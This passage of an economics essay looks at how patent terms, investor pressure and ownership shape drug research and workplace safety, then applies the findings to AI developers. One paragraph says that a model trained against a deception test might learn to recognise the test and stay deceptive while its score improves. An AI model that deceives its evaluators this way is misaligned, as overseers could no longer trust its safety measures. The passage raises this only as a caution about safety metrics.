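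Budish and colleagues used this link to test whether companies avoid research that is slow to pay off. They give the example of two prostate cancer trials with results published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial of a drug for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body and has a five-year survival rate of about 20%. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for localized cancer, which is still confined to the prostate and has a five-year survival rate of about 80%. Both treatments extended patients' lives.

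### Impatience and the patent clock

A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one before human trials begin, because a rival could otherwise patent the drug first. Cheap copies appear once the patent expires, so each year of testing leaves the company one less year to sell the drug without competition. If the company is also too impatient, it undervalues the years that remain.

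Budish and colleagues put both effects into one model. Suppose a drug has a probability *p* of success and reaches the market *L* years after the company patents it, and the patent lasts *T* years. Let *c* be the value today that the company places on a dollar due in a year, and *s* the value that society places on it. (Both allow for the chance that a better drug comes along.) Each dollar of yearly profit is then worth

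*p* × (*c*ᴸ − *c*ᵀ) / (1 − *c*)

to the company, and each dollar of yearly benefit is worth

*p* × *s*ᴸ / (1 − *s*)

to society. The company's sum stops when the patent expires, while society's continues for as long as the drug is useful. The company develops the drug if the yearly profit, multiplied by the company's figure, covers the cost of the trials.

A longer wait lowers a drug's value to both the company and society, so even an ideal planner would run fewer slow trials. But the company's value falls faster than society's if the company is more impatient (*c* is less than *s*) or if the patent term starts before the drug goes on sale. If testing takes as long as the patent lasts, the drug is worth nothing to the company, however much it is worth to patients.

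Suppose companies had developed both prostate treatments and filed their patents when the trials started. When each trial ended, the metastatic drug would have 17 years of patent left and the localized treatment would have two. With equal yearly sales and a discount rate of 10%, the metastatic drug is worth about 19 times as much to a company. If the benefits to society continue indefinitely and are discounted at 3%, the metastatic drug is worth only about 1.6 times as much to society. Society would prefer the localized treatment if it did twice as much good each year, but a company would still choose the metastatic drug even if the localized treatment earned ten times as much each year.

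The next table separates the two causes by showing how many times more the metastatic drug is worth to a company than the localized treatment, first with the patent term running during the trial and then with equal protection for both treatments after approval.

| Company's discount rate | Patent runs from the start of the trial | Equal protection after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
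| 10% | 19.3 | 4.2 |

In this example, the limited patent term matters more than the company's impatience. Even a company as patient as society would value the metastatic drug almost 11 times as highly as the localized treatment. Since 1984, US law has let some companies extend a patent by half a year for each year in trials, up to a total of five years, as long as the extended patent runs no more than 14 years after approval. That would give the localized treatment seven years of protection instead of two, and reduce the ratio between the two drugs' values from 19 to about 7.

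### Fewer trials where patients live longer

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues combined a National Cancer Institute registry of trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. The registry lists the cancer types and stages each trial accepted, so they could count the trials open to each of 201 patient groups.

Metastatic cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Localized cancers, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. More than 17,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had returned, which usually means a poor outlook, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer made little difference.

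Blood cancers offer a way to check whether early cancers are simply harder to study, or whether patients are less willing to pay for treatment. Doctors can tell whether a leukaemia drug is working by counting blood cells, and the FDA accepts such counts as a surrogate endpoint, an early measure used in place of the outcome that matters. A trial that uses a surrogate can finish quickly even if patients live for many years. Among 39 cancer drug approvals that Budish and colleagues could check, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of the rest.

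Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. But among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too. Budish and colleagues used this comparison to estimate that shortening the wait by one year would raise research by 7–23%.

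This is good evidence that long waits reduce research, but not that companies neglect slow research, since a patient government would also prefer quick results. The comparison between private and public funding comes closer to showing neglect. When the survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder. However, the registry doesn't list the funder for about half of all trials, and public bodies may take on slow research because companies won't, which would widen the gap.

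Prevention trials are among the slowest, because researchers must wait for healthy people to develop cancer. The FDA had approved six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. For cervical cancer vaccines, for example, the FDA accepted infection with the virus that causes the cancer as a surrogate for the cancer itself.

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of the long waits. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, except among the deadliest cancers. If survival for other cancers had improved in the same way, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For all patients diagnosed in the United States in 2003, the total loss is around 890,000 life-years, with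 a margin of error from roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million. At $100,000 per life-year, that is $89bn, with a range of $7bn to $172bn.

The study does not measure the harm that short-termism causes. Shorter trials would bring more research even from companies as patient as society, and many cancers may have no surrogate as reliable as a blood count. The study also cannot separate the effect of short-termism from that of the fixed patent term. The gap between private and public research could come entirely from the patent term, in which case more patient shareholders would not close it. Public subsidies for slow research would help in either case, but starting the patent term at approval would remove only the part of the gap that the patent term causes.

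### Companies with only one drug

Drug companies also have to decide when to give up on a drug. Human trials usually run in three phases. Phase I tests safety, typically on fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests whether the drug works, using up to a few hundred people, and Phase III may involve thousands. The phases cost large companies an average of about $15m, $24m and $86m respectively, in 2000 prices.

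Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from listed companies. They compared established drug companies with early-stage ones, which had revenue of no more than $30m, usually no product on the market, and only one or two in development.

They expected managers of the early-stage companies to keep developing drugs for too long. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $24m and has a one-in-five chance of leading to a drug worth $100m. The trial loses $4m on average, so shareholders would want to stop. Managers at an established company can put the money into another drug. Managers at a company with only one drug may lose their jobs if they stop, and their expertise may become less valuable, so they may carry on at the shareholders' expense. They may also be too optimistic about a drug they have spent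 years developing.

A shortage of cash should restrain them, because they would have to persuade outside investors to pay for the trial. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore divided the early-stage companies into those with less than $30m in cash and those with more.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
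| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The early-stage companies with more cash took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs went further. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% at established companies. The early-stage companies with little cash behaved much more like the established ones.

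Early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and the few that reached the market sold less, averaging $108m in their third year against $204m. The pursuit of bigger breakthroughs therefore does not seem to justify their higher failure rate. Established companies' greater experience of running trials could explain why early-stage companies did worse in general, but not why the early-stage companies with more cash did worst.

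The groups are small, and companies with plenty of cash may differ in other ways. Some may have raised their money when investors were paying high prices for biotechnology shares and asking few questions. Still, the pattern fits the idea that managers were spending shareholders' money to keep their only project going. Pressure from investors looked harmful in the studies of corporate research, but here investors who could withhold money would have stopped trials that rarely helped patients. Alliances with large drug companies did not provide the same discipline. Almost two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs had one, and these drugs moved into Phase II about as often as those without one.

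### A windfall for established companies

*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) studied companies that already had a drug on the market and found that extra money had a better effect. Like the study of hedge fund campaigns, it judged a drug's novelty by its chemical structure. For example, the cholesterol drug Zocor shares 82% of its structure with the earlier drug Mevacor.

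The FDA eventually approved 18% of the drugs in the data, but a drug that was one standard deviation more novel was 4.4 percentage points less likely to succeed. Stock market reactions implied that its patents were worth about 10% more despite the higher risk of failure. Shareholders who own many companies should welcome such drugs, since gains on some will tend to offset losses on others. A company may avoid them because a failure could leave it short of cash, and raising money from outsiders is expensive.

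To test this, Krieger and colleagues used a 2003 law that extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to prescription drugs taken at home. The law was a windfall for companies whose drugs for older people still had years of patent protection. But those companies might also have developed more drugs because they expected older people to buy more, or because they were at a different stage in their research.

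The researchers therefore compared companies with similar customers and similar patent lives overall. For example, two companies might each sell the same two kinds of drug, one with 75% of its sales to older people and the other with 50%. Each company has one patent that will expire soon and one that will last. The company whose lasting patent covers the 75% drug gains more from the law, even though the two companies are otherwise alike.

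Among 270 companies, those with one standard deviation more exposure to the windfall started 11% more drugs. The increase came from novel drugs, with no detectable rise in close copies. The companies also started more drugs for children, so they were not just responding to the new demand from older patients. Krieger and colleagues estimated that for each 1% increase in research spending, companies started 1.0–1.6% more of the most novel drugs, but at most 0.3% more of the closest copies.

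Most of the response came from companies that had held little cash relative to their assets. Those with ample cash showed no significant change, although the difference between the two groups was not always statistically significant. The increase began in 2004, two years before the new insurance took full effect, although a smaller interim programme had started by then. Krieger and colleagues concluded that most of these companies could already have paid for novel drugs, but had held back for fear of running short of money later. Activist hedge funds had the opposite effect, pushing drug companies towards close copies of existing drugs.

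Both studies find that money makes companies take more risks, but the results differ because the companies had different choices. An established company could spend a windfall on the best of several new ideas, while a company with a single weak drug could either keep testing it or admit failure.

### From drugs to AI models

Some AI safety research takes even longer to show results than a cancer trial. Nobody can run a trial that ends in a catastrophe, so developers rely on early measures, such as how often a model deceives its testers or how often a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon. Such measures can make impatient investors more willing to pay for safety work, much as using blood counts as an early measure encouraged leukaemia research.

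A substitute measure helps only if improving it also reduces the harm. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA does not itself drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. Similarly, training a model to pass a test for deception could teach it to recognise the test. The score would improve and the money would appear well spent, but the developer would have rewarded work that did not make the model less deceptive.

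Cancer researchers could check blood counts against decades of survival records. The FDA can also correct mistakes. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on less certain surrogates, on condition that the company runs a follow-up study, and it can withdraw the drug if the study fails. AI developers have no comparable record of large-scale harm, so they can't check whether their tests predict it.

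A single company also has little reason to fund the search for a reliable measure, because its rivals would benefit too. The US government paid for the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Drug companies then used blood pressure and cholesterol as surrogate endpoints in their own trials. An AI developer that proved a safety test reliable and published it would likewise help its rivals as well as itself, and more patient investors would not remove that problem.

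A larger difference is that AI models mostly need no approval before sale. A drug company cannot sell a drug until the trials are over, so an impatient company chooses a drug with shorter trials. An impatient AI developer can instead release a model before the slow safety work is finished. The cancer evidence shows which projects companies choose when testing is compulsory, but not how much testing they would skip if they could.

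The approval requirement also limited the damage from the early-stage companies' weak drugs. Most failed in trials before the public could buy them, though the failures harmed shareholders and the patients who took part. An AI developer that depends on its next model has a similar reason to carry on after a worrying test, but may face no regulator who can stop it. A developer with other products could more easily cancel a model, although the established companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study were choosing between drugs, not between a drug and an unrelated business.

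Investors are also less likely to stop a dangerous AI model than a weak drug. A drug that doesn't work is worth little to shareholders, so abandoning it benefits both them and patients. A dangerous model may still make money for shareholders, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

An AI developer may not depend on 20-year patents, but competition can limit its lead to a much shorter period. If it expects rivals to match its new model within 12 months, a three-month delay for safety uses up a quarter of that lead, even if its owners are willing to wait decades for a profit.

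Drug companies used their windfalls to develop novel drugs. An AI developer might likewise spend a windfall on safety research that could easily fail, or it might just as well build a larger and less predictable model. Customers could be using that model before anyone had tested it as thoroughly as the FDA requires for a new drug.

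## Genentech and Novo Nordisk: drug companies with long-term owners

A rich owner that doesn't plan to sell should be able to shield a drug company from activist hedge funds and shortages of cash. Two successful companies had such owners for decades. The Swiss drug company Roche owned most of Genentech, an American biotechnology company, and let Genentech's managers run it. This arrangement somewhat resembles Google's ownership of the AI laboratory DeepMind. A Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but owns only a minority of its shares. The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI with a minority stake.

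### Roche buys most of Genentech

Genentech was founded in 1976 to make medicines by genetic engineering. By 1990 it had about 2,000 employees and sales of half a billion dollars a year, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, but it had to pay for testing many new drugs. That February Roche agreed to invest $2.1bn for a 60% stake. The Los Angeles Times' *Roche Buys Up Genentech Stock* reported that $492m would go into Genentech itself, which was about a year's sales. Roche used the rest to buy half of the existing shares at 65% above their market price. Other investors kept the remaining 40%, and Genentech's shares stayed on the stock market.

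Roche had a practical reason not to interfere. Much of a biotechnology company's value lies in its scientists, who can leave, and the newsletter Pink Sheet called keeping them a major challenge for Roche. According to Genentech's *Schedule 14D-9* (2009), Genentech's managers continued to choose its strategy and drugs, while Roche nominated up to three directors and none of Roche's employees took part in daily management. Genentech had reason to stress its independence in this filing, because its independent directors were resisting a takeover by Roche. But Swissinfo's *Roche signals U-turn with Genentech offer* also described Roche's policy as one of autonomy.

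Genentech's spending on research and development rose from under $200m in 1990 to more than $450m in 1996, nearly half of its revenue. It launched Rituxan, a lymphoma drug developed with another biotechnology company, in 1997 and Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, in 1998.

### The terms of the 1999 relisting

In June 1999 Roche used its option to buy the rest of Genentech, paying about $3.8bn. It owned the whole company for a month and rewrote Genentech's internal rules in that time. By March 2000 it had sold about 42% of the shares back to the public for $9.3bn, about $5.5bn more than it had paid, and it still controlled the company.

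Genentech and Roche's *Affiliation Agreement* (1999) required the approval of Roche's directors to buy or sell a substantial part of the business (normally 10% of its assets, income or revenue), issue more than a small number of new shares, or buy shares back. It did not require their approval for the research budget or the choice of drugs. Roche held three of the seven board seats, and Genentech's chief executive and three independent directors held the others, so Roche's directors could not set the research programme by themselves.

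However, these terms did not guarantee the research budget. Roche could demand board seats in proportion to its shareholding at any time, which would have given it a majority. Genentech's scientists were free because Roche chose not to use that power. The other shareholders had firmer protection, because Roche could merge with Genentech only if it won a majority of their votes or paid at least the average of two investment banks' valuations.

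A separate agreement gave Roche the option to sell Genentech's drugs outside the United States. Roche could wait until a drug had finished Phase II trials, then repay half of what Genentech had spent on it and cover three-quarters of the later costs of developing it for its first use. If the three phases cost $15m, $24m and $86m, Roche would pay $84m of the $125m total. If the drug failed in Phase II, Roche would normally pay nothing. Genentech therefore carried most of the risk of early research but had help with the most expensive stage.

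Roche also paid Genentech a royalty of 12.5% on the first $100m of a drug's sales and 15% after that. In 2008 it paid Genentech $1.5bn in royalties, another $868m for products and $138m under other contracts. These payments made up about a fifth of Genentech's revenue.

### Autonomy or money

By 2008, when Roche tried to buy the rest of the company, Genentech's yearly revenue had reached about $12bn and it was spending more than $2bn a year on research and development. Swissinfo reported that Roche credited its own investment with helping Genentech to "focus on innovation and long-term projects". Genentech's *Not Business as Usual* instead emphasises Roche's "hands-off approach", and Pink Sheet (2008) said that Genentech closely guarded its independence and had a culture that encouraged scientists to pursue their own research.

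Roche's money and Genentech's autonomy both date from the 1990 deal, so comparing Genentech before and after it cannot separate their effects. Money equal to a year's sales made a large difference in 1990, but by the 2000s Genentech could pay for research out of its own drugs. Roche's later payments were mostly for products that Roche sold, and another foreign partner would have paid for those too. Roche's money therefore probably mattered most in the early years, while its restraint mattered throughout. Comparing Genentech with Roche's own laboratories would keep the owner the same, but the two largely worked on different kinds of drug.

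### The 2009 takeover

The arrangement broke down over share ownership, not research. In late 2007 Roche asked for the right to buy more shares and protect its larger stake from later dilution. Genentech's independent directors refused in April 2008 to grant this without something in return, and a Roche representative warned of "consequences". In July Roche offered $89 a share, or $43.7bn, for the 44% of Genentech it didn't own. The independent directors rejected this as too low and in December asked for $112 a share. Roche's chairman, Franz Humer, assured them several times during the talks that he wanted to keep Genentech's research independent.

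In February 2009 Roche took a lower offer of $86.50 a share directly to the shareholders. The two sides settled in March at $95 a share, or $47bn in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roche to take over Genentech for $47 billion*. The independent directors got a price 7% above the first offer but could not make Roche keep an ownership structure it no longer wanted.

The Associated Press (2009) reported that research and early development would operate as an "independent center" on Genentech's California campus. Genentech had promised its executives bonuses to stay through the takeover, including $8.7m for the chief executive, Arthur Levinson. He still gave up the job in 2009, and the heads of finance and product development left the company. The head of research, Richard Scheller, stayed until 2014. In 2010, Roche announced 4,800 job cuts worldwide, mostly outside research.

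Genentech stopped publishing its own accounts after the takeover, so its research spending before and after cannot be compared directly. Drug approvals are also slow to reflect a change of owner, since the breast cancer drugs Perjeta and Kadcyla, approved in 2012 and 2013, were already in development when Roche took over. The departures and job cuts show that the company changed, but not that its research became worse or less ambitious.

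### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a nonprofit with no owners. At the end of 2024 it held 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.1% of the votes through a holding company, according to the foundation's *Ownership*. Its share of the votes is larger than its share of the capital because Novo Nordisk has dual-class shares. Suppose 24 of 100 shares are A shares with ten votes each and 76 are B shares with one vote each. An owner with all the A shares and four B shares has 28% of the capital but 244 of the 316 votes, or 77%. The A shares don't trade on the stock market, so an activist fund cannot buy them.

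The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require it to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and a sister company. The foundation must prevent its holding company from selling the A shares. It may give up control only if its board considers it necessary to keep the business competitive, for example in a merger. Giving up control also requires a two-thirds vote of the board and the consent of the Danish foundation authority. Changing the foundation's purposes requires a unanimous vote.

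The foundation's board elects its own new members, except for those whom employees choose. At least two must have a medical or scientific background. Members serve one-year terms but can stand again until they are 75. Outside shareholders have no vote on the board's membership. The charter does not set minimum research spending, and a "stable basis" for commercial activities can also justify cutting costs.

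### The foundation intervenes

Novo Nordisk's shares rose steeply after Wegovy went on sale in 2021, then fell as Eli Lilly won customers with a more effective drug. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025) reported that the share price had dropped by more than 53%. Jørgensen's successor, Mike Doustdar, announced in September that he would cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs. In October the company closed its cell therapy research, which included work on a possible cure for type 1 diabetes.

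That month the foundation also disagreed with the company's board about replacing directors. The foundation wanted to replace more of them and to do it sooner, and the chair and six other independent directors stepped down. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates. The company's new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016. The foundation's published policy a year before the election had been to support chairs who were independent of it and to keep an arm's-length relationship with the company.

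Not every Danish foundation approves of such intervention. The chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that the dispute had confirmed her foundation's decision to take the opposite approach.

The foundation's control still limits what other shareholders can demand, although it did not save jobs or the cell therapy programme. Thielst (2026), in *Novo forsøger at genvinde tillid*, interviewed two investors who had sold their shares after Novo Nordisk made acquisitions instead of buying back stock. One of them, the fund manager Kurt Kara, thought the company should give up its own research and concentrate on manufacturing. An activist fund with similar doubts about research could campaign for board seats at DuPont, but at Novo Nordisk it would lose any vote that the foundation opposed. The foundation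 can support a proposal to narrow the company's formal purposes only after a two-thirds vote of its own board and approval from the Danish authorities.

### Foundation-owned companies in general

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for a statistical comparison. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. The study adjusted for size, industry and profitability, and made separate comparisons with large companies and family companies. The table shows how foundation-owned companies differed from each group. Equity is the part of a company's assets not financed with debt, and the investment index runs from 0 to 1.

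| Measure | All other companies | Large companies | Family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving per year, after a profit | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Managers leaving per year, after a loss | 0.02 more | 0.02 fewer | 0.07 more |
| Long-term investment index | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

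Foundation-owned companies had less debt, which should make them less likely to fail or to gamble with lenders' money. They also kept their managers longer when profitable, but after a loss that difference disappeared or reversed. Among large companies, though, a loss did not affect manager turnover in a clearly different way under foundation ownership. Jørgensen's removal therefore fits a wider pattern, although Novo Nordisk was still highly profitable when he left.

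The evidence on research spending is weaker. The investment index records only whether a company reports any, not how much, and many unlisted companies don't report it. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, found that foundation-owned companies made up 5–10% of the economy but accounted for most of its research and development spending. But Novo Nordisk and several of the other foundation-owned companies make drugs, and drug companies spend heavily on research whoever owns them.

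Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Much of this gap arises because founders often hand a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed earlier never became foundation-owned. Counting only companies that reach 30 removes this distortion. Of these, 30% of the foundation-owned companies were gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

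Even that comparison does not show that foundations help companies survive. Founders choose whether to create one, and they may do so because the company is already sound, has little debt and can pay for its own growth. As Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge, long-term habits could lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* found that sales grew more slowly after a handover to a foundation, though founders may also hand over companies whose fastest growth is already over.

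*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied listed companies in more than 40 countries and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as similar companies with other owners. The results were stronger in fields such as life science, where outsiders find it hard to judge a company's work. Among foundation-owned companies, unlisted ones invested more and were more profitable than listed ones. A stock market listing may therefore still put some pressure on a company even when a foundation holds most of the votes.

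*Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped to fund the 2018 study, which examines such foundations as owners. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence.

### When long-term ownership protected research

Genentech and Novo Nordisk both had a secure income during their best years. Patents protected Genentech's drugs from copies, and Novo Nordisk sold insulin to people who needed it for life. Their owners rarely had to choose between research and the company's survival, so it is hard to credit the companies' success to patient owners alone. Bell Labs also did well on a protected income, and its parent company had millions of ordinary shareholders.

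Novo Nordisk is better evidence of how competition affects long-term owners, because its ownership hardly changed. For years it shared most of the world's insulin market with two other companies, and the foundation that controls it mostly left the board alone. The foundation intervened within about a year of Eli Lilly's gains in weight-loss drugs, although its charter and voting control were the same as before. Long-term owners still lose money when a rival takes their customers, and a foundation that must keep its shares cannot avoid the loss by selling.

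Both owners also knew enough about drug development to judge the companies' work. Roche had its own drug researchers, who could examine Genentech's trial results before deciding whether to license a drug. Novo Nordisk's foundation had scientists on its board, and its chair, Sørensen, had run the company. An owner without such knowledge would have to rely on managers to tell it which slow projects deserved more time. But expertise made it easier for the owners to intervene, since Roche could absorb Genentech into its own business and Sørensen could take over as chair of Novo Nordisk's board.

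Frontier developers have faster-moving rivals than either company had in its quiet years, and most still depend on outside funding. Their owners also have less reason to wait for results from safety research than Roche and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had to wait for a new drug, because much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company.

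## Airlines, factories, nursing homes and nuclear plants: finances and accidents

A company's research output is a poor guide to whether it harms people. Airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants must report accidents and injuries to the US government, which also has records of nursing home patients' deaths. Economists have compared these records with the companies' finances and ownership.

### Profits and airline accidents

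*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) relates accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. It uses the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. The estimates adjust for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected every airline.

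Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was only borderline statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Consistently better management at some airlines, which could both raise profits and prevent accidents, is therefore unlikely to explain the link.

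Profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. At the smallest of the 35 airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents and 4–8% fewer reported incidents, meaning hazards that caused no serious injury or damage. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may leave them less freedom to cut back. The incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

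The relationship between airlines' finances and accidents may not be linear. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and each 10% deviation from the target, up or down, lowered the likelihood by 7%. A shortage of money alone would not explain this pattern, since it would make the worst-performing airlines the most dangerous. An airline just short of its target may have more to gain from trimming maintenance than one that is certain to miss it.

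### Debt and cash in factories

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched a government survey of injuries at about 25,000 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. They studied injuries because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, which is often part of the cost of training, maintenance or slower production.

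Cohn and Wardlaw compared injury rates at the same workplace in different years between 2002 and 2009. When the parent company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by 22 percentage points, the injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5% higher. Injuries had no connection with debt in later years, so companies were probably not borrowing because of accidents. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself.

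Companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The credit crisis that began in 2007 left companies with a lot of debt to repay in 2008 short of money. Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more to spend on their other businesses. In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

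Injuries generally fell after windfalls and rose after shortfalls, especially at companies with more debt. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's cash flow lowered its injury rate by an estimated 8–12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test, for example, covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden difference between them is unlikely to explain all the results.

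Companies do not always spend extra money on safety. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in state taxes on company profits. Injuries rose by 6% in the year after a tax increase, or by 9% compared with workplaces just across the state border, but did not fall after a tax cut. The average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points, which seems too small for a cash shortage alone to explain the rise in injuries. The effect was stronger at companies that only just met investors' expectations, so managers may have been protecting reported profits.

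Lenders can also affect safety before a company misses a payment. Loans usually come with covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum net worth, and lenders have the right to demand early repayment if a company breaches one. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, compared companies just above and just below such minimums. If the minimum is $100m, a company worth $99m is much like one worth $101m, except that its lenders can demand early repayment.

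In the year after a breach, recorded workplace safety offences rose by 22% and fines by 83%. Offences rose only at companies that had no credit rating or were already heavily in debt, and the effect was weaker where unions were strong. The data come from government enforcement, so they may miss injuries that never led to a penalty. Companies near the cut-off may also adjust their accounts to stay above it. Still, the finding qualifies the idea that lenders make a company more careful, because even if they stop it from taking reckless financial risks, the cost cuts that protect their money can endanger its workers.

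An older study, Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, found that debt had the opposite effect. It used 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies had fewer violations, as Rose's results would suggest, but so did companies with more debt. The link with debt was stronger at companies with low profit margins. Golbe and Filer suggested that managers who fear bankruptcy may take extra care to avoid a costly accident, or may run the whole plant more efficiently.

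Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the older study was small, did not remove permanent differences between plants, and counted violations instead of injuries. A company short of money might keep the guards on its machines, which inspectors check, but cut training, where inspectors are less likely to notice. Golbe and Filer had warned that indebted companies may prefer safety equipment that lenders can see and claim. However, Chatterjee and colleagues also counted violations and found that they rose, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the conflicting results. Fear of bankruptcy might make managers careful until lenders step in and demand savings, but none of these studies tests that.

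Cohn and Wardlaw's results deserve more weight, because they measured injuries and could follow the same workplaces through sudden changes in cash.

### Companies that just meet forecasts

A listed company's share price often drops when its earnings fall just short of stock market analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or narrowly beat the forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. Between 2002 and 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group and one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication. Injury rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a company only just met the forecast, after adjusting for other differences.

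These companies also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily adjust. That is close to what Stein's model predicts for spending that investors can't see. The evidence is indirect, because Caskey and Ozel could not observe which managers were trying to reach a forecast, and a rush of orders could both raise a company's earnings to the forecast and overwork its staff.

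Analysts may also help keep workers safe. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Outside attention could therefore help when it covers safety itself and do harm when it focuses on a single earnings figure.

### When private equity buys a factory

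A private equity fund buys whole companies, largely with borrowed money, and usually sells them within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that injuries fell after funds bought listed companies, even though short horizons and heavy debt should both make workplaces more dangerous.

A study of 244 company buyouts compared injuries in the four years before and after each purchase with those at similar workplaces under other owners. The injury rate fell by 11–15%, starting in the second year after the purchase. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, which suggests that the companies had become safer and were not just hiding injuries. Most of the job cuts came at workplaces where injuries were already rare, so the closure of dangerous sites doesn't explain the decline.

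Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more data, watched operations more closely and sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years. "You don't have that luxury in a public environment," one former private equity executive said of such planning. Injuries fell most at companies that, before the buyout, were followed by many analysts and had shareholders who traded frequently. Injuries did not detectably change when the company was already private, although that sample was small. Both results suggest that leaving the stock market helped reduce injuries.

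The main weakness of this evidence is that buyout funds choose which companies to buy, and may pick those whose operations they expect to improve. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt, so debt still seemed to do harm. But a fund that plans to sell a company can benefit from making it safer if buyers value safety. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

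### Coal mines under listed owners

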